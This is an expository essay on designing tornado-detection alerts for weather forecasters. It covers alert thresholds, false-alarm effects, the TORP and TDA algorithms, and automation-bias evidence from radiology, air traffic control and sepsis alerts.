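Let *p* be the chance that the storm has a tornado the forecaster has missed. Let *C* be the loss caused by a reanalysis, mainly from taking attention away from other storms, and *L* the loss that a timely warning would avoid. Let *r* be the chance that the forecaster finishes the reanalysis in time and reaches the right decision.

Every alert costs *C*. It brings a benefit of *L* only if there is a missed tornado and the reanalysis succeeds, so its expected benefit is *p* × *r* × *L*. The alert is worth raising when that benefit exceeds the cost:

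*p* > *C* / (*rL*)

Suppose the benefit of a timely warning is 50 times the burden of an ordinary reanalysis. The threshold then depends on *r* and on whether the forecaster is so busy that this burden doubles.

| Chance that the reanalysis succeeds in time | Threshold at the usual cost | Threshold at double the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.5% | 5% |
| 0.4 | 5% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 40% |
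| 0.02 | 100% | Never worth raising |

During a large outbreak, storms change quickly and alerts queue up, so *r* falls. *C* also rises, because the minutes spent on an alert are taken from other dangerous storms. The same alert is therefore worth less when the stakes are highest. On a quiet afternoon, when the threshold is 2.5 percent, an alert with a 14 percent chance of being right is well worth raising, but a forecaster with a one-in-ten chance of finishing in time would do better to ignore it.

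A larger *L* can offset a smaller *r*, unless *r* is zero. If a storm is heading for a city and a timely warning is worth ten times as much, the threshold stays the same when *r* falls from 0.8 to 0.08.

Time is only part of *r*. In May 2024, as Morrison reports in *AI is improving Pittsburgh's tornado forecasting, but its full potential isn't clear*, an AI model called Nadocast gave a 3 to 5 percent chance of tornadoes southwest of Pittsburgh two days ahead. That was hundreds of times the normal chance, and with two days in hand another look cost little. Forecasters at the local office did look again, but they found nothing worrying in the weather data and assumed the model was wrong. Three tornadoes followed on 11 May. The same thing happened a week later, this time with six tornadoes. The forecasters had plenty of time, but the second look failed because they could not see what the model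 was responding to. (These two cases don't show that the model's probabilities were right. A sound forecast of 3 to 5 percent comes to nothing at least 95 times in 100, and those occasions don't make the news.)

The rule leaves out two harms of false alerts. A forecaster may reanalyse a harmless storm and issue an unnecessary warning, and a forecaster who has seen too many false alerts may stop paying attention to alerts altogether.

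### Algorithms that forecasters stopped using

The Tornado Detection Algorithm (TDA), which the Norman office used on 3 May 1999, did well in its developers' original case studies. On larger datasets, its detection rate was only about 5 to 17 percent, according to *The 2021 Hazardous Weather Testbed Experimental Warning Program Radar Convective Applications Experiment* (Sandmæl, Smith and colleagues, 2023). The Mesocyclone Detection Algorithm (MDA) produces many spurious detections, largely because of velocity data errors and ground echoes.

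In 2019, 35 people, including forecasters from the NWS and the Department of Defense, tested a proposed replacement for the MDA. The overwhelming majority said they did not use the existing MDA in their work. They gave three reasons: they distrusted it because of its false alarms, their official training encouraged them to rely on base data, and its display included a large table that they could not move.

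Opinions of the TDA had not improved by 2021, when 18 forecasters tested its proposed replacement. Five had never used the TDA, and nine of the other 13 used it rarely or never. Some called it "terrible", "useless" and "unusable".

No one can say how much of this the false alarms caused. A forecaster who was trained to favour base data and dislikes the table may have rarely used the MDA anyway. The participants had also volunteered to try new algorithms, and the people asking the questions were developing them. Still, an algorithm that forecasters have removed from their screens recovers nothing, however good its detection rate. One of these algorithms helped to bring forward a warning in 1999, but twenty years later many forecasters would not have seen its alert.

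### A detector that gives a probability

The Tornado Probability Algorithm, or TORP, is the proposed replacement for the TDA. The TDA compares neighbouring velocity measurements with fixed thresholds and reports whether there is a tornadic signature. TORP gives a probability, so the alert threshold is a separate choice.

TORP first finds places with strong azimuthal shear, a measure of how sharply the radial velocity changes across the radar beam. For each place, it calculates 62 quantities, most of them from radar data within 2.5 kilometres. Some come from dual-polarisation measurements, which can reveal debris in the air. The radars could not make these measurements when NSSL wrote the TDA. A random forest, a machine-learning model here made up of 500 decision trees, then estimates the probability of a tornado. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests until it reaches a group of similar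 cases from the training data. The share of tornadic cases in that group is the tree's estimate, and TORP averages the 500 estimates.

Sandmæl, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *The Tornado Probability Algorithm*, trained the model on data from 2011 to 2016 and tested it on data from 2017 and 2018. They counted a probability of 50 percent or more as a predicted tornado.

| Algorithm and test | Detection rate | False-alarm ratio |
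|---|---|---|
| TORP, full test data | 57% | 50% |
| TDA, including detections far from any storm report | 17% | 72% |
| TORP, storm reports only | 61% | 17% |
| TDA, storm reports only | 17% | 4% |

The TDA's false-alarm ratio is 4 percent in one row and 72 percent in another, although the algorithm and its true detections are the same. The lower figure comes from the stricter comparison, which includes only places where somebody reported severe weather and so removes nearly all the chances for a false alarm. A false-alarm ratio means little unless we know which harmless cases the test included.

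TORP does much better than the TDA on detection in both comparisons, though the exact size of the gap is less certain. Sandmæl and colleagues say that both algorithms were tested on the same 11,089 data points in the storm-report comparison, but their published counts for TORP add up to 18,113.

The 50 percent false-alarm ratio also depends on how common tornadoes are in the data. They made up 6.9 percent of TORP's full test data, which came from radar scans made around the times of storm reports. If they made up 1 percent, as in the 10,000-storm example, and TORP's detection and false-alert rates stayed the same, only about 12 percent of its alerts would be right. But the test scored TORP at separate moments. TORP may miss a tornado on one scan and catch it on the next, so it could detect more than 57 percent of tornadoes at least once.

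The *C*/(*rL*) rule requires accurate probabilities. TORP's are accurate only above about 55 percent, and lower values tend to overstate the chance of a tornado. This is probably in part because training gave the rare tornadic cases extra weight so that they counted as much as the common harmless ones. An office that wanted a true threshold of 10 percent would have to use past cases to find the corresponding displayed value.

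That value would vary by region. In the NWS's Western Region, where the training data included only 186 tornadic cases, TORP detected 17 percent of tornadic cases at the 50 percent threshold, with a false-alarm ratio of 85 percent. Lowering the threshold to 40 percent raised detection to 27 percent and the false-alarm ratio by about three percentage points.

The decision to lower the threshold depends only on the extra alerts. For every 100 tornadic cases, the higher threshold produces about 113 alerts, of which 17 are right, and the lower one produces about 225, of which 27 are right. Lowering it adds 112 alerts and 10 detections, so about 9 percent of the extra alerts are right. If a warning is worth 50 reanalyses and forecasters have an 80 percent chance of succeeding in time, only 2.5 percent need to be right. If their chance is only 20 percent, the requirement rises to 10 percent and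 the extra alerts are not quite worth having. These comparisons overstate the benefit of the lower threshold, since forecasters will already have warned for some of the 10 additional cases.

TORP applies a less visible threshold before the alert threshold, automatically assigning a probability only where the shear exceeds a fixed value. In a large set of storm reports, 8 percent of the samples with a tornado in progress fell below that value. Lowering the alert threshold would not catch these cases, but a forecaster can click on a storm to request a probability for it.

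Most forecasters in the 2021 test preferred setting the threshold themselves to stricter automatic filtering, which might have removed detections of real tornadoes in places with weak echoes. Many of TORP's false detections had probabilities below 20 percent, and a slider added during the test let forecasters hide them. The forecasters also became more tolerant of false alarms once they understood which kinds of bad data caused them.

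One forecaster's experience shows why a single threshold might not suit every day. While working through an archived case with a line of storms, the forecaster missed a weak tornado and then noticed that TORP had given its circulation a high probability compared with the others. When a new circulation reached the same range, 40 to 45 percent, the forecaster issued a warning 10 to 12 minutes before the tornado formed. A fixed threshold of 50 percent would have raised no alert. But the forecaster had lowered the threshold based on one earlier tornado, which will sometimes lead to a false warning. The experiment had no control group, so it can't show how often such adjustments help.

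TORP had not replaced the TDA by autumn 2026. NSSL's *Tornadoes*, an undated web page, says that forecasters currently use the TDA and that TORP is still being tested. The Radar Operations Center, which maintains the radar network's software, describes the new tornado algorithm as still in development. The center's *Release Notes* (2026) for that year's software, Build 24.0, do not list TORP among the enhancements, and its *Radar Product Improvement* does not list TORP among the near-term projects, which include work for Build 25. That build is due around February 2027, according to the National Weather Service's *Change to NEXRAD Level II on or about February 15, 2027* (2026).

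Forecasters already have another machine-learning product, ProbSevere, which estimates the chance that a storm will produce a tornado within an hour. It combines rotation measured by several radars with lightning data and information about the storm's surroundings. The National Weather Service announced an upgrade in 2025 that it said would improve detection of severe storms, reduce false alarms and make the probabilities more reliable.

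### Controllers who kept responding

The experience with the TDA and the MDA fits what researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In laboratory experiments, people who get many false alarms often respond more slowly, and some stop responding altogether.

Air traffic control offers a test of the story in real work. Controllers use radar to keep aircraft apart, and software raises a conflict alert when two aircraft appear to be heading too close together. Wickens, Rice and colleagues examined the radar tracks around 497 of these alerts in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009). They determined whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed its path, how long the controller took to respond, and whether the aircraft ended up closer than the rules allow.

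Forty-seven percent of the alerts were false. Wickens and colleagues did not find that controllers at facilities with more false alerts responded to true ones less often or more slowly, as would be expected if the cry-wolf effect were strong. Those facilities did not have more losses of separation either. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

This last finding may explain the others. A controller who is already watching two aircraft can tell almost at once whether an alert about them is true, so a false one takes little time and causes little confusion. The alert also concerns something the controller is currently responsible for. By contrast, a forecaster who gets a TDA detection may have to examine several radar sweeps to tell whether it is real, and can simply take the product off the screen.

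Facilities differ in traffic and staffing as well as in false alerts, and either difference could have hidden a modest cry-wolf effect in the study. Also, if controllers usually notice a conflict before the alert fires, their responses reveal less about the rare conflicts they overlook, which the alert is meant to catch.

Other measurements suggest that 47 percent is far from the worst case. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 percent of conflict alerts at en route facilities were nuisances, along with 91 percent of warnings that an aircraft was too low. They based this estimate on how long alerts lasted and on whether and when controllers responded. It measures usefulness more than accuracy, since a correct alert may give a controller no new information.

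At the extreme, *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 short-term conflict alerts from a West African control system over 11 months. Expert reviewers classified 313 as false, so a controller who ignored every alert would have been right more than 99 percent of the time. The finding that controllers kept responding when about half their alerts were false is weak evidence of what they would do when nearly all of them are.

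### Compliance and reliance

Human-factors researchers divide trust in an alert into compliance, which means acting when it sounds, and reliance, which means trusting that all is well when it is silent.

False alerts mainly damage compliance. If only one alert in 50 matters, a busy forecaster will put off checking the next one, or glance at it and move on. The time lost reduces *r*, which raises the probability at which the next alert is worth checking. A threshold that looked sensible when forecasters responded promptly may therefore be too low a month later.

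Missed events mainly damage reliance. After an algorithm fails to alert on a tornado, forecasters learn that the absence of an alert means little and go back to checking every storm themselves.

That loss of reliance is closer to what we want in a safety net, though it would be a failure in the many automated systems meant to save people the work of checking. Forecasters need to analyse storms whether or not an alert has sounded, so the safety net needs high compliance and low reliance. This is a reason to set the threshold somewhat higher than detection alone would suggest. A few extra misses do limited harm if forecasters never took the absence of an alert to mean they could skip the analysis, but extra false alerts make them less likely to respond when one sounds.

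People can also lose both kinds of trust at once. Forecasters who distrusted the MDA because of its false alarms also stopped trusting its silence. They stopped using it, so they lost its true alerts too.

Missed events also do harm, and a threshold high enough to eliminate false alerts would leave few alerts to comply with. The TDA missed at least five in six tornadoes, and about seven in ten of its detections were false. Changing its threshold could have improved one of these rates only by making the other worse.

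### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Hospitals face the same choice with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early treatment matters. Software monitors the patient's records and prompts a doctor or nurse to reassess them when the patient's risk looks high.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reports a test of a widely used model from the medical-records company Epic on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At the threshold examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18 percent) and caught only a third of the sepsis cases. About 12 percent of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

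Only 183 of the flagged patients had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics from their doctors, and this smaller number is the more important one for a safety net. It amounts to 2.6 percent of the flagged stays, or about one in 38, close to the one in 50 in the invented tornado example. The alert could have led to earlier treatment for at most these 183 patients, and only if every alert had come early enough and persuaded somebody to act.

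Results for another system, TREWS, were more encouraging. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals who had not received antibiotics before their alert. After adjustment for differences between patients, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. This is consistent with the idea that an alert's value depends on how quickly people respond, but patients were not randomly assigned to quick or slow responses. Clinicians may have responded faster when the illness was easier to recognise or more staff were on shift, and the adjustment may not have removed such differences.

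*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence, from a randomised trial of about 60,000 patients on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. The wards switched on their alerts in a random order. Before a ward did so, the software recorded alerts without showing them to staff. The alert used a crude rule based on blood pressure, breathing rate and mental state, and it fired for about 15 percent of patients on wards where staff could see it. After adjustment, the risk of death in hospital within 90 days was 15 percent lower with the alerts (95 percent confidence interval 7 to 23 percent).

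The wards switched at different times during the Covid-19 pandemic, so this result depends on how well the analysis separated the alerts' effect from other changes over those months. It is still a useful corrective to the Michigan figures. An alert that fires for one patient in seven will often be wrong, but it may still be worth having if a bedside check takes a few minutes (a small *C* in the rule) and prompt treatment saves lives (a large *r* and *L*).

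### Working down a list

A fixed threshold produces few alerts on a quiet day and far too many during a storm outbreak. With a ranked list, the software puts the storms in order, and the forecaster works down from the top for as long as time allows.

Suppose eight storms reach a threshold of 20 percent, with tornado probabilities of 70, 55, 45, 40, 35, 30, 25 and 20 percent, and the forecaster has time to reanalyse three. If the alerts look alike and the forecaster takes them in no particular order, those three storms will produce 1.2 tornadoes on average. If the alerts are ranked by probability, the top three will produce 1.7 on average. The forecaster does the same amount of work either way, and with ranking nobody has to guess in advance how busy the day will be.

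Forecasters used TORP in roughly this way in the 2021 test, examining the circulations with the highest probabilities first. Ordering storms by probability also gives some weight to the size of the loss, because TORP tends to assign higher probabilities to more damaging tornadoes.

Ranking storms by probability alone still gives the wrong order for a safety net. Suppose the forecaster has already issued a warning for the 70 percent storm, so another look would add little. The 55 percent storm may produce a tornado within two minutes, which leaves a one-in-ten chance of reanalysing it in time, while the chance for the 45 percent storm is six in ten. Multiplying *p* by *r* gives 0.055 for the 55 percent storm and 0.27 for the 45 percent storm. If the possible losses are similar, the forecaster should start with the 45 percent storm, even though it ranks third by probability. If some storms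 take longer to reanalyse than others, the list should rank them by expected benefit per minute.

Returns fall as the reviewer moves down the ranking. In the Norwegian mammography data, each percentage point of examinations in the top 2 percent included, on average, about 7 percent of the interval cancers, while each point in the next 8 percent included only about 3 percent. Even a reviewer with unlimited time would want to stop at *C*/(*rL*).

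A ranked list also needs a threshold, because some storm is always at the top, even on a day when none is dangerous, and the forecaster would waste time on it. A forecaster absorbed in one storm may not look at the list, so a list alone can't call them back to another. The simplest combination is an alert that fires when a storm that has no warning rises above the threshold, and a list that shows where that storm ranks among the others.

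The list is harder to use for storms than for mammograms, because a mammogram stays the same while it waits to be read, whereas TORP's probability for a storm can change dramatically from one radar scan to the next. A list that followed every change would keep changing order while the forecaster was reading it. Averaging the last few scans would steady the list but make it slower to react to a storm that is intensifying quickly. If a tornado forms within minutes, that delay could use up most of the forecaster's time to respond.

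## Designing the alert so that it prompts a new analysis

When an alert fires, the forecaster can dismiss it, issue a warning because of it, or go back to the radar data and judge the storm again. Only the last uses the forecaster's skill. Dismissing alerts unread recovers no missed tornadoes. A forecaster who issues a warning for every alert only adds delay to what an automatic system would do, and in the earlier example of 10,000 storms would issue 495 false warnings along with 80 correct ones.

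Designers can influence how people respond to an alert by choosing when to show the algorithm's output, what to include in it and what answer to require. The best evidence on timing comes from medical imaging, where researchers can select cases in which the AI is wrong and measure what the person reading the image does.

### Showing the machine's opinion from the start

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of one's own reading of the evidence. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard reporting scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI system but was in fact simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

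Two later experiments used real AI software and had the same people read the same images with and without it. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, gave nine radiologists 20 scans of the brain's arteries and told them to look at the software's marks before the original images. Half the scans had at least one false mark, often on a harmless loop in a vessel. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 pilot study by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham. Ten people read 60 screening cases, including 14 in which the AI had missed the cancer.

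| Readers and measure | Compared with | Score in that comparison | Score when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced, correct ratings | Other mammograms, AI right | 80% | 20% |
| Same study, moderately experienced | Other mammograms, AI right | 81% | 25% |
| Same study, very experienced | Other mammograms, AI right | 82% | 46% |
| Kim and colleagues, inexperienced, no suspicion of an aneurysm at a false mark | Same vessels, no AI | 63% | 23% |
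| Same study, moderately experienced | Same vessels, no AI | 60% | 47% |
| Same study, very experienced | Same vessels, no AI | 63% | 63% |
| AuntMinnie, cancers found among those the AI missed | Same cases, no AI | 71% | 39% |

The largest drops are also the hardest to interpret. Dratsch's team acknowledged that it had not tested the radiologists without the AI, Diagnostic Imaging reported. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder than the rest, some of the drop came from the images. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice because the system was simulated.

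Experience helped in both studies, though it protected radiologists much more in Kim's, which had only three at each level. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with radiology residents, similarly found that misleading output nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage residents on malignant cases, while residents who had completed a breast-imaging rotation did about as well as before.

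The Nottingham result matters most for a safety net, because there the AI failed to mark cancers. When its marks were on screen from the start, the readers missed many cancers that they had found unaided. Eye tracking showed that they also looked slightly less, with 0.44 fixations a second compared with 0.47. That change is much smaller than the fall in detection, so the readers may have looked at some of the cancers and judged them harmless because the AI had not marked them. A forecaster who watches an algorithm's icons all evening could come to dismiss storms without icons in the same way, and the safety net would then weaken the analysis it is meant to back up.

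Showing the output early still has benefits. In Kim's study, the inexperienced radiologists found 69 percent of the aneurysms unaided and all of them with the AI, and the average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds. People under pressure will want that help, but they may also rely on it more.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first unaided and then with an AI at least two weeks later. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

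The result looks worse for a yes-or-no decision. The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25 percent, the level that one kind of DNA test requires. The experts switched to the AI's side 67 times in 560 assessments, and 38 of those switches replaced a right answer with a wrong one. An AI can therefore improve people's estimates on average while making their yes-or-no decisions slightly worse. Some of the 67 switches would probably have happened without the AI, since people rarely give identical estimates twice, but the study had no second unaided round to measure how many.

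Harmful switches were equally common with and without the countdown. With the countdown, however, the experts' average error in those cases rose from 19 to 28 points, and they moved further towards the AI's estimates overall. Forecasters in an outbreak face a different kind of pressure, from a queue of storms, which the experiment did not reproduce.

### Deciding before the alert appears

PRAIM showed its alert only after the radiologist's own reading. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. One group saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other recorded provisional diagnoses before seeing the output and could then revise them.

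The radiologists who decided first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely revised a diagnosis when the AI's differed, and in those cases they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. They took no longer, but they rated the AI as less useful. Because the AI was more accurate than the participants, some of the advice they resisted would have helped. However, the radiologists who saw the advice from the start benefited only marginally, because they also followed the AI's mistakes.

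Committing to a decision protects the first analysis, but it may also lead people to defend it, and a safety net is useful only if people sometimes change their minds. Even so, PRAIM's radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts after committing to a reading. Those alerts were rare and marked a suspicious region, whereas Fogliato's participants had to compare a long list of AI outputs with their own. People may reconsider more readily when the disagreement is about one specific place.

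Researchers call designs like this cognitive forcing, meaning that the software makes people think before they can accept its advice. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), cognitive forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions. But the same review cites an experiment with 373 participants on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias. Fogliato's team notes that making people wait while a deliberately slow algorithm loads has improved performance in some experiments but made decisions take longer. Forecasters don't have time for an artificial delay.

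Having people decide before they see the AI's answer doesn't remove the bias either. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography experiment, participants gave a diagnosis before and after seeing the AI's feedback. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6 percent among students and 4.3 percent among qualified radiographers.

Trying to influence people's attitude to the AI beforehand, for example in a training manual, is unlikely to replace a well-timed alert. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a 2023 pilot study, tried different kinds of "attitudinal priming" on four groups of mammogram readers and found no significant difference between the groups, though a pilot could easily miss a modest effect.

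Forecasters never finish analyzing a storm, so the closest equivalent for them is to hide the algorithm's output until a storm crosses the alert threshold with no warning in force. This keeps most of their analysis independent of the algorithm, but it also hides the earlier, weaker detections that some forecasters use to decide where to look.

### What the alert should show

A bare alarm is quick to notice but leaves the forecaster to search every storm on the screen. Adding the location removes most of that work. A probability indicates how urgently to look, the underlying radar images let the forecaster check the detection, and a trend shows whether the rotation is strengthening. Each addition also takes up screen space and the forecaster's time.

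Sandmæl and colleagues tried several of these together in their 2021 testbed evaluation. Eighteen forecasters, 16 from the National Weather Service and two from the US Air Force, took part over three separate weeks. They worked remotely in pairs on archived and live storms, using TORP and a new mesocyclone algorithm. TORP's detections appeared as triangles shaded by probability, and the mesocyclone algorithm's as circles shaded by the strength of rotation. Hovering over an icon opened a list of details, with labels such as "high" or "extreme" for some values and markers for rising or falling values.

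The shading helped forecasters rank circulations. This is a good use of a probability because people go to the data without being told what to conclude. But a number can also anchor people's judgment. Rosbach's experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own earlier one. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on housing estimates in which a confidence score helped people judge when to trust a model. Fogliato's radiologists could also see confidence scores, but they still followed wrong advice more often when the advice came first.

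A low score can be reassuring. In one normal case from the Nottingham study, six of the ten readers marked a false positive when reading unaided. With the AI, they saw three prompts, scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and only two marked a false positive. The others may have been reassured by the low scores. A forecaster who was reassured by a 35 percent chance of a tornado would be making a serious mistake, because a storm with that probability is extremely dangerous.

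Evidence helps only if it is quick to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. This is a reason for a tornado alert to open the velocity image at the right place, where a trained forecaster can see whether there is rotation. A long list of the algorithm's inputs is harder to check. The testbed forecasters liked having details on demand but found the default list too long and asked for a shorter, adjustable one.

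They also valued the trend markers and wanted a graph covering a longer period. A trend can show that a storm is strengthening before any single value looks alarming, but it requires several radar scans, and the software has to follow the same circulation through all of them. The mesocyclone algorithm sometimes linked a detection to a different one further along the storm's path, which produced false trends. The developers later corrected the tracking and added trails behind the icons, coloured by their earlier values.

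Combining displays also caused problems. One forecaster saw the two algorithms' icons on the same circulation in colours that implied different levels of threat, and had to stop and work out why. A merged product avoids this. The University of Oklahoma describes one that combines TORP, ProbSevere and a short-range forecast system into a single likelihood, updated every five minutes, but the forecaster can't tell from a single shade which of the three to check.

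The forecasters said they used the algorithms to keep track of many storms and to gain confidence in a warning they were already considering. Eight of the 18 said the mesocyclone algorithm had made them consider warning for a storm they would otherwise not have noticed, which is what a safety net should do. Four more said "maybe". The added confidence is harder to assess. Seventeen of the 18 agreed that TORP increased their confidence, and some said that with its support they no longer needed to wait for one more radar scan before warning.

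Skipping that scan could save minutes, or it could be automation bias, and the experiment had no control group to distinguish the two. The algorithm also uses the same velocity data as the forecaster, so its agreement is weaker support than a second radar or a spotter would give. Large hail can contaminate those data and raise TORP's probability. Some participants felt safer when both algorithms marked the same feature, but both look for shear in the velocity data, so the same error could affect both. A facilitator also encouraged the pairs to discuss what they saw, and the developers changed the display between weeks. Both probably made the icons more useful than they would be to a tired forecaster working alone.

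In a similar testbed in 2016, Ling, James and colleagues found that forecasters used automated guidance to validate their own analysis when the two agreed, but trusted their own analysis more when the two disagreed. That habit would be a problem with a safety-net alert, which is useful only when it conflicts with what the forecaster has done so far. An alert that only repeats the algorithm's output is easy to dismiss, so it should show the forecaster the velocity data.

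### Ignoring, acknowledging and giving reasons

The least disruptive alert is one that the forecaster can ignore, but it is easy to miss, and no one can tell afterwards whether the forecaster saw it. Requiring a click to acknowledge it doesn't prove that the forecaster read it.

People may click past an alert out of habit or after careful judgement, and the override rate alone can't distinguish the two. Hospital prescribing systems warn doctors about drugs that may interact, and in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, doctors at one hospital overrode 92 percent of 7,098 such alerts. Many of these overrides may have been correct. *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support* lists reasons for overriding, including that the doctor already knew about the interaction or was monitoring its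 effects. But *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that after enough false alerts, overriding becomes a habit and clinicians overlook the true ones.

Requiring a reason for overriding an alert does not ensure a new analysis. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a 2025 study of an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts and had to choose a reason from a list. In 650 of the 742, or 88 percent, they said that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient. Choosing one of these reasons closes the alert whether or not the doctor follows through. In another 182 cases, doctors asked for a reminder at the next visit, a delay that is often acceptable for high blood pressure but would not be for a tornado.

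Requiring a reason also makes rejecting an alert more work than accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. If a forecaster can accept an alert with one click but must type a sentence to reject it, some false alerts will become false warnings because the forecaster is busy.

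The written record adds to the pressure. Two of Kim's radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding they doubted, because of the possible legal consequences. A forecaster whose name would be recorded on a rejected alert might issue a warning for the same reason. According to the radiological society RSNA, whose journal published the mammography experiment, Dratsch suggested that making people feel accountable for their decisions could reduce automation bias. That might work if reviewers question unnecessary warnings as closely as missed tornadoes, but if they investigate only the misses, accountability will encourage people to obey the alert.

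Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. A forecaster would be in this position if required to justify each rejection without being given time to examine the storm.

### A worked example

Suppose a line of storms is crossing an office's area, and the radar repeats its lowest sweep every two minutes. From past cases, the office has found that a displayed TORP value of 40 percent means a true chance of about one in ten, and it has chosen that as its threshold.

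TORP estimates the tornado probability for a circulation in the line at 22 percent at 5:58 p.m. and 31 percent at 6:00. The forecaster sees neither value because the software hides detections below the threshold. Hiding them protects the forecaster's own analysis, but a visible icon might have drawn attention to the storm four minutes earlier.

At 6:02 the value reaches 43 percent. No warning covers the circulation and nobody is drafting one, so the alert fires. Waiting for the next sweep to confirm the detection would prevent some false alerts caused by bad data, but it would delay every true alert by two minutes. This office accepts the extra false alerts to avoid that delay.

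The alert sounds a short tone and outlines the circulation on the map the forecaster is already using. The label reads "rotation increasing, no warning in force" and recommends no action. An explicit instruction to warn would be faster to follow, but forecasters would also act on it faster when it was wrong. The outline doesn't cover the map or block the keyboard, so a forecaster can finish a warning for another storm, but may then forget the alert. The outline's shade shows one of three levels of probability, enough to rank several alerts. The exact figure appears only when the forecaster holds the mouse over the outline. This small delay makes forecasters less likely to decide from the number before looking at the storm.

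One keystroke opens the last three sweeps of velocity and reflectivity at that spot, the velocity from the next elevation angle up, and the dual-polarisation data that can reveal debris. Examining them takes longer than reading a percentage, but the forecaster may notice that the rotation appears in only one sweep, or that hail has probably corrupted the data. The forecaster can also open the full radar display, since a close view of one circulation does not show the structure of the rest of the line.

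With one keystroke, the forecaster can choose to warn, not to warn, or to look again after the next sweep. Starting a warning for the storm also closes the alert. Looking again delays the decision by two minutes, and the software allows it only once per alert because repeated delays could use up the time in which a warning would help. This limit will sometimes force a decision on thin evidence. If the forecaster decides not to warn, the alert returns only if the probability rises substantially, which prevents repeated interruptions but could delay a chance to correct a mistake.

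The software does not prompt the forecaster for a reason at the time. The forecaster can add one after the storms have passed, though by then the details may be hard to remember. The software records when the alert fired, which images the forecaster opened, and the decision. In this case, the forecaster opens the images at 6:03, sees the rotation tightening over three sweeps and at both elevation angles, and issues a warning at 6:04.

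If the forecaster had not warned and a tornado had followed, the same record would help the office find out why. If the forecaster never opened the images, the alert had failed to prompt a new analysis. If the forecaster opened them and still saw no threat, the office would need to examine that judgement and whether the images showed enough to support a better one.

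## Calculating whether there is time to reanalyse

In the worked example, the alert fired at 6:02 and the forecaster issued a warning at 6:04. Two minutes were enough because the forecaster was free to look and the tornado had not yet formed. Before switching an alert on, an office can use archived storms and timed simulations to estimate how often both conditions will hold.

### The test for a single alert

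The test compares two lengths of time, both counted from the moment the alert fires:

time available = the alert's lead time − time to issue the warning − time people need to reach shelter

time needed = noticing the alert + leaving the current task + reanalysing the storm + deciding

An alert works as a safety net only if it leaves enough time to respond. The lead time should be calculated from storms that forecasters missed, because an algorithm may well flag obvious storms earlier than those.

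The Tornado Detection Algorithm's median lead time on 3 May 1999 was two minutes. If issuing a warning takes 30 seconds and reaching shelter takes 90, the forecaster has no time left to reanalyse.

The result is hardly better if we count only the forecaster's work. In 2014, forecasters in a testbed tried prototype software that replaced the fixed warning area with a moving one and a probability that changed over time. *Evaluation of a Probabilistic Forecasting Methodology for Severe Convective Weather* reports that they produced these forecasts "in a timely manner". If we assume that each forecast took between 30 seconds and 2 minutes, then with a two-minute alert the fastest forecaster would finish 90 seconds before the tornado touched down, and the slowest just as it did. This is only an illustration, because the lead time comes from a different system fifteen years older. The calculation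 also favours the alert, because it leaves out the time needed to notice it and to leave another storm, and because half of the 1999 lead times were two minutes or less.

An alert that comes too late for the first houses may still help people further along the path. The F5 tornado of 3 May stayed on the ground for nearly an hour and a half, so an alert two minutes before it formed would have given people near the end of its track more than an hour. An office should therefore run the test for places at several distances along the path. It should expect brief tornadoes to fail the test, because one that lasts a minute gives people at the end of its path at most a minute more than people at the start.

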